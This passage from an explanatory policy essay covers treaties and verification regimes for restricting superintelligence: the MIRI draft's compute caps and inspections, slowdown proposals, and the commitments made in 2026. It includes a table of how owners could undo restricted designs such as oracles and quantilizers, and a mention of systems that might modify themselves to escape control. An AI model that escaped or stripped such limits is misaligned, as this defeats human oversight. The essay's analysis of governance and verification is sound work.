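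Scher and colleagues accept that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they could treat the harder task as secondary, because existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. That has changed. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26 per cent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. A treaty that only limited new training would not restrict such work.

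Some restricted designs would be much easier to inspect than others.

| Design | What inspectors could check | How an owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | That the output line can carry only a few bits | Rewire the machine |
| Counterfactual oracle | The reward rule and the device that triggers erasures | Retrain it on answers that people read |
| Scientist AI | The training data, the objective and the guardrail | Remove the guardrail, or add software that acts on the answers |
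| Myopic system | The reward rule | Train it further on later rewards |
| Reduced-impact AI | The penalty and its weight | Lower the weight, and in some versions retrain |
| Quantilizer | The imitator and the fraction *q* | Change one number |

Inspectors' existing methods are well suited to checking a limit built into hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in place around the world. Inspectors could similarly seal the output line of a low-bandwidth oracle, and they could keep the random device for a counterfactual oracle in their own custody. A seal would not protect a limit that is set by a number in a program the operator adjusts every day.

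If inspectors can't tell which systems are restricted, governments could treat every sufficiently capable system as a potential agent and ban it. This is safer, but it removes a reason to build restricted designs, since a company that accepted the disadvantages of building an oracle would face the same ban as one that built an agent. Governments could instead license a few designs whose limits they can check and keep the machines under constant supervision, but they would be relying on that supervision to work.

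### The MIRI team's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues chose the broad ban. Their draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, which is the kind of outcome-based definition the lawyer criticised. But inspectors would not have to apply that definition, because the draft treats anyone who breaks the training limits without permission as trying to build a superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

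The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto. A technical body would do the daily work, and its director could tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days if delay would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the draft aims to include every country.

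The rules for new training depend on its size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, builders need no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption, for example for self-driving cars or medical technology.

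For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the limit on further training would be 10^23 FLOP. Anyone can already download many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they might be able to stop people from improving them much.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them, often remotely. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

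Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables would let a company serve its customers but not train a large new model. Inspectors can see this physical limit, but a new training method could make it obsolete.

Such methods are one reason the draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or produce more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), cut the computation needed for training about sevenfold. To enforce the restriction, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.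 This is more practical than it sounds because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, but a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

Under the draft, people could keep using existing models under supervision and could research particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials. The draft has no separate provision for a restricted superintelligence. Training a full-scale Scientist AI would almost certainly exceed the cap. Its methods might also count as forbidden research, because they are new ways of training a general system. LawZero could ask for an exemption, but either the United States or China could veto it.

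A government that suspects a breach can request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approves unanimously, the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The unanimity rule means the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence services, forbidding anyone to hide sites from satellites, and offering asylum to people who report violations.

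Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country that breaks the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those fail, other members could use further means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the country's project. The agreement would gather chips in known places partly to make them easier to disable. Countries outside the agreement would have great difficulty buying AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

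The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of demonstrated success in making AI systems safe, broad agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and a single development project under global supervision.

### Slower routes to the same technology

The AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to slow AI development instead of stopping it. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan that Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026 would have the United States and China agree on a "verified slowdown" that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would advance gradually and disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

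Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more limited proposal in November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wants laws that require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and the government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

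The waiting period would matter more as AI research sped up. Suppose a company takes four months to build each new model. A wait of two or three months would stretch that to six or seven. If automation cut the building time to a week, the company could produce about 50 generations a year without the rule but only four or five with it. The rule wouldn't limit how much each generation improved on the last, although Amodei would add safety thresholds that companies had to meet before continuing.

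Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Casar replied that the country should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Under any of these plans, a company could build an agent instead of an oracle at any level of ability the rules allowed.

The slower plans have one advantage for checking restricted designs. An evaluator who works in a company's office every day might see that an engineer has connected an oracle to software that acts, which an inspector who counts chips can't. If companies also had to publish their training objectives and describe the software around their models, outsiders could check those statements against what the evaluators saw. A treaty on restricted designs would probably need both MIRI's chip tracking to find the builders and evaluators like Amodei's to find out what they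 had built.

Some leading researchers favour a similar combination. InfoCom reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and others called for auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much research AI was doing. They also proposed limits on how fast AI's abilities may grow, and monitoring of high-stakes experiments so that someone could stop them.

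### Commitments in December 2026

Governments have agreed to much less than this. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They are carrying out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises from September. The accord's name is misleading because President Trump has told his administration to call all AI "super intelligence".

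Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed. Later that month, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

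None of these commitments limits what kind of system anyone may build. A company that hired auditors and reported any serious incident could turn an oracle into an agent without breaking its promises under the Accord or the Paris Call.

Existing American policy doesn't impose such a limit either. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes an executive order from June 2026 under which companies may voluntarily share advanced models with the government before release. The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further by banning superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what its sponsors call a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. But Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*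 (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. A separate Senate bill, described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, comes closer to Aguirre's line because it would have a government programme assess systems that can act autonomously for long periods, have human-level ability in most fields, and might modify themselves to escape control.

The prospects for a treaty looked poor in September. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in, and Roll Call reports that he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles that month that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be such a regulator. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and suggest starting with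 measures to build confidence and openness between governments.

### Objections and replies

Inspectors might not catch a secret breach. Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people have to know about them. If each of 200 people has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project each year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With five people it is about 5 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a hidden data centre than a few engineers who secretly remove a guardrail. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty to build a superintelligence themselves.

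Governments have sometimes handled this problem by agreeing only on what they could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were hard to detect. A first AI treaty could cover large training runs and postpone restrictions on software until inspectors have better methods. This would provide little assurance about oracles, but it might keep the number of builders small enough to supervise more closely later.

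An agreement could also concentrate power. The MIRI draft would give two governments a veto over advanced AI training in every member country, and the means to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. To guard against abuse, they would define the inspectors' authority narrowly, share control among countries and make decisions public. Their comparison is persuasive if somebody is about to build a controllable superintelligence. It is less likely to satisfy a country with no seat on the council, which would have to trust the two strongest AI powers not to use the inspections to protect their own lead.

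Aguirre admits that waiting would also delay cures for diseases, which he calls a real loss, but he thinks that narrow tools in the hands of human scientists would provide most of what people want from AI. He argues that people can still have any further benefits of superintelligence once they know how to build it safely, whereas a disaster would be permanent. But patients who die during the delay would not receive those benefits. Allowing well-supervised oracles would reduce the loss, which is one of the better reasons to work out how to inspect them.

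Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, is a danger because the largest companies know most about the technology and would probably supply many of the experts who decided which training methods to approve. They could also afford compliance more easily. An inspection regime that cost $20 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but it would ruin a start-up with revenue of $10 million. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* against creating a regulator that could be misused to concentrate power in a few companies. Exempting small training runs, as the MIRI draft does, would protect most start-ups, but not a small company that wanted to train a large oracle.

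Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still want governments to develop better ways of checking agreements between countries that don't trust each other. One possibility is a chip that can report what it is doing and resist tampering. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips secure enough to resist a government trying to cheat in secret. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress, so they thought it would still take two to five years.
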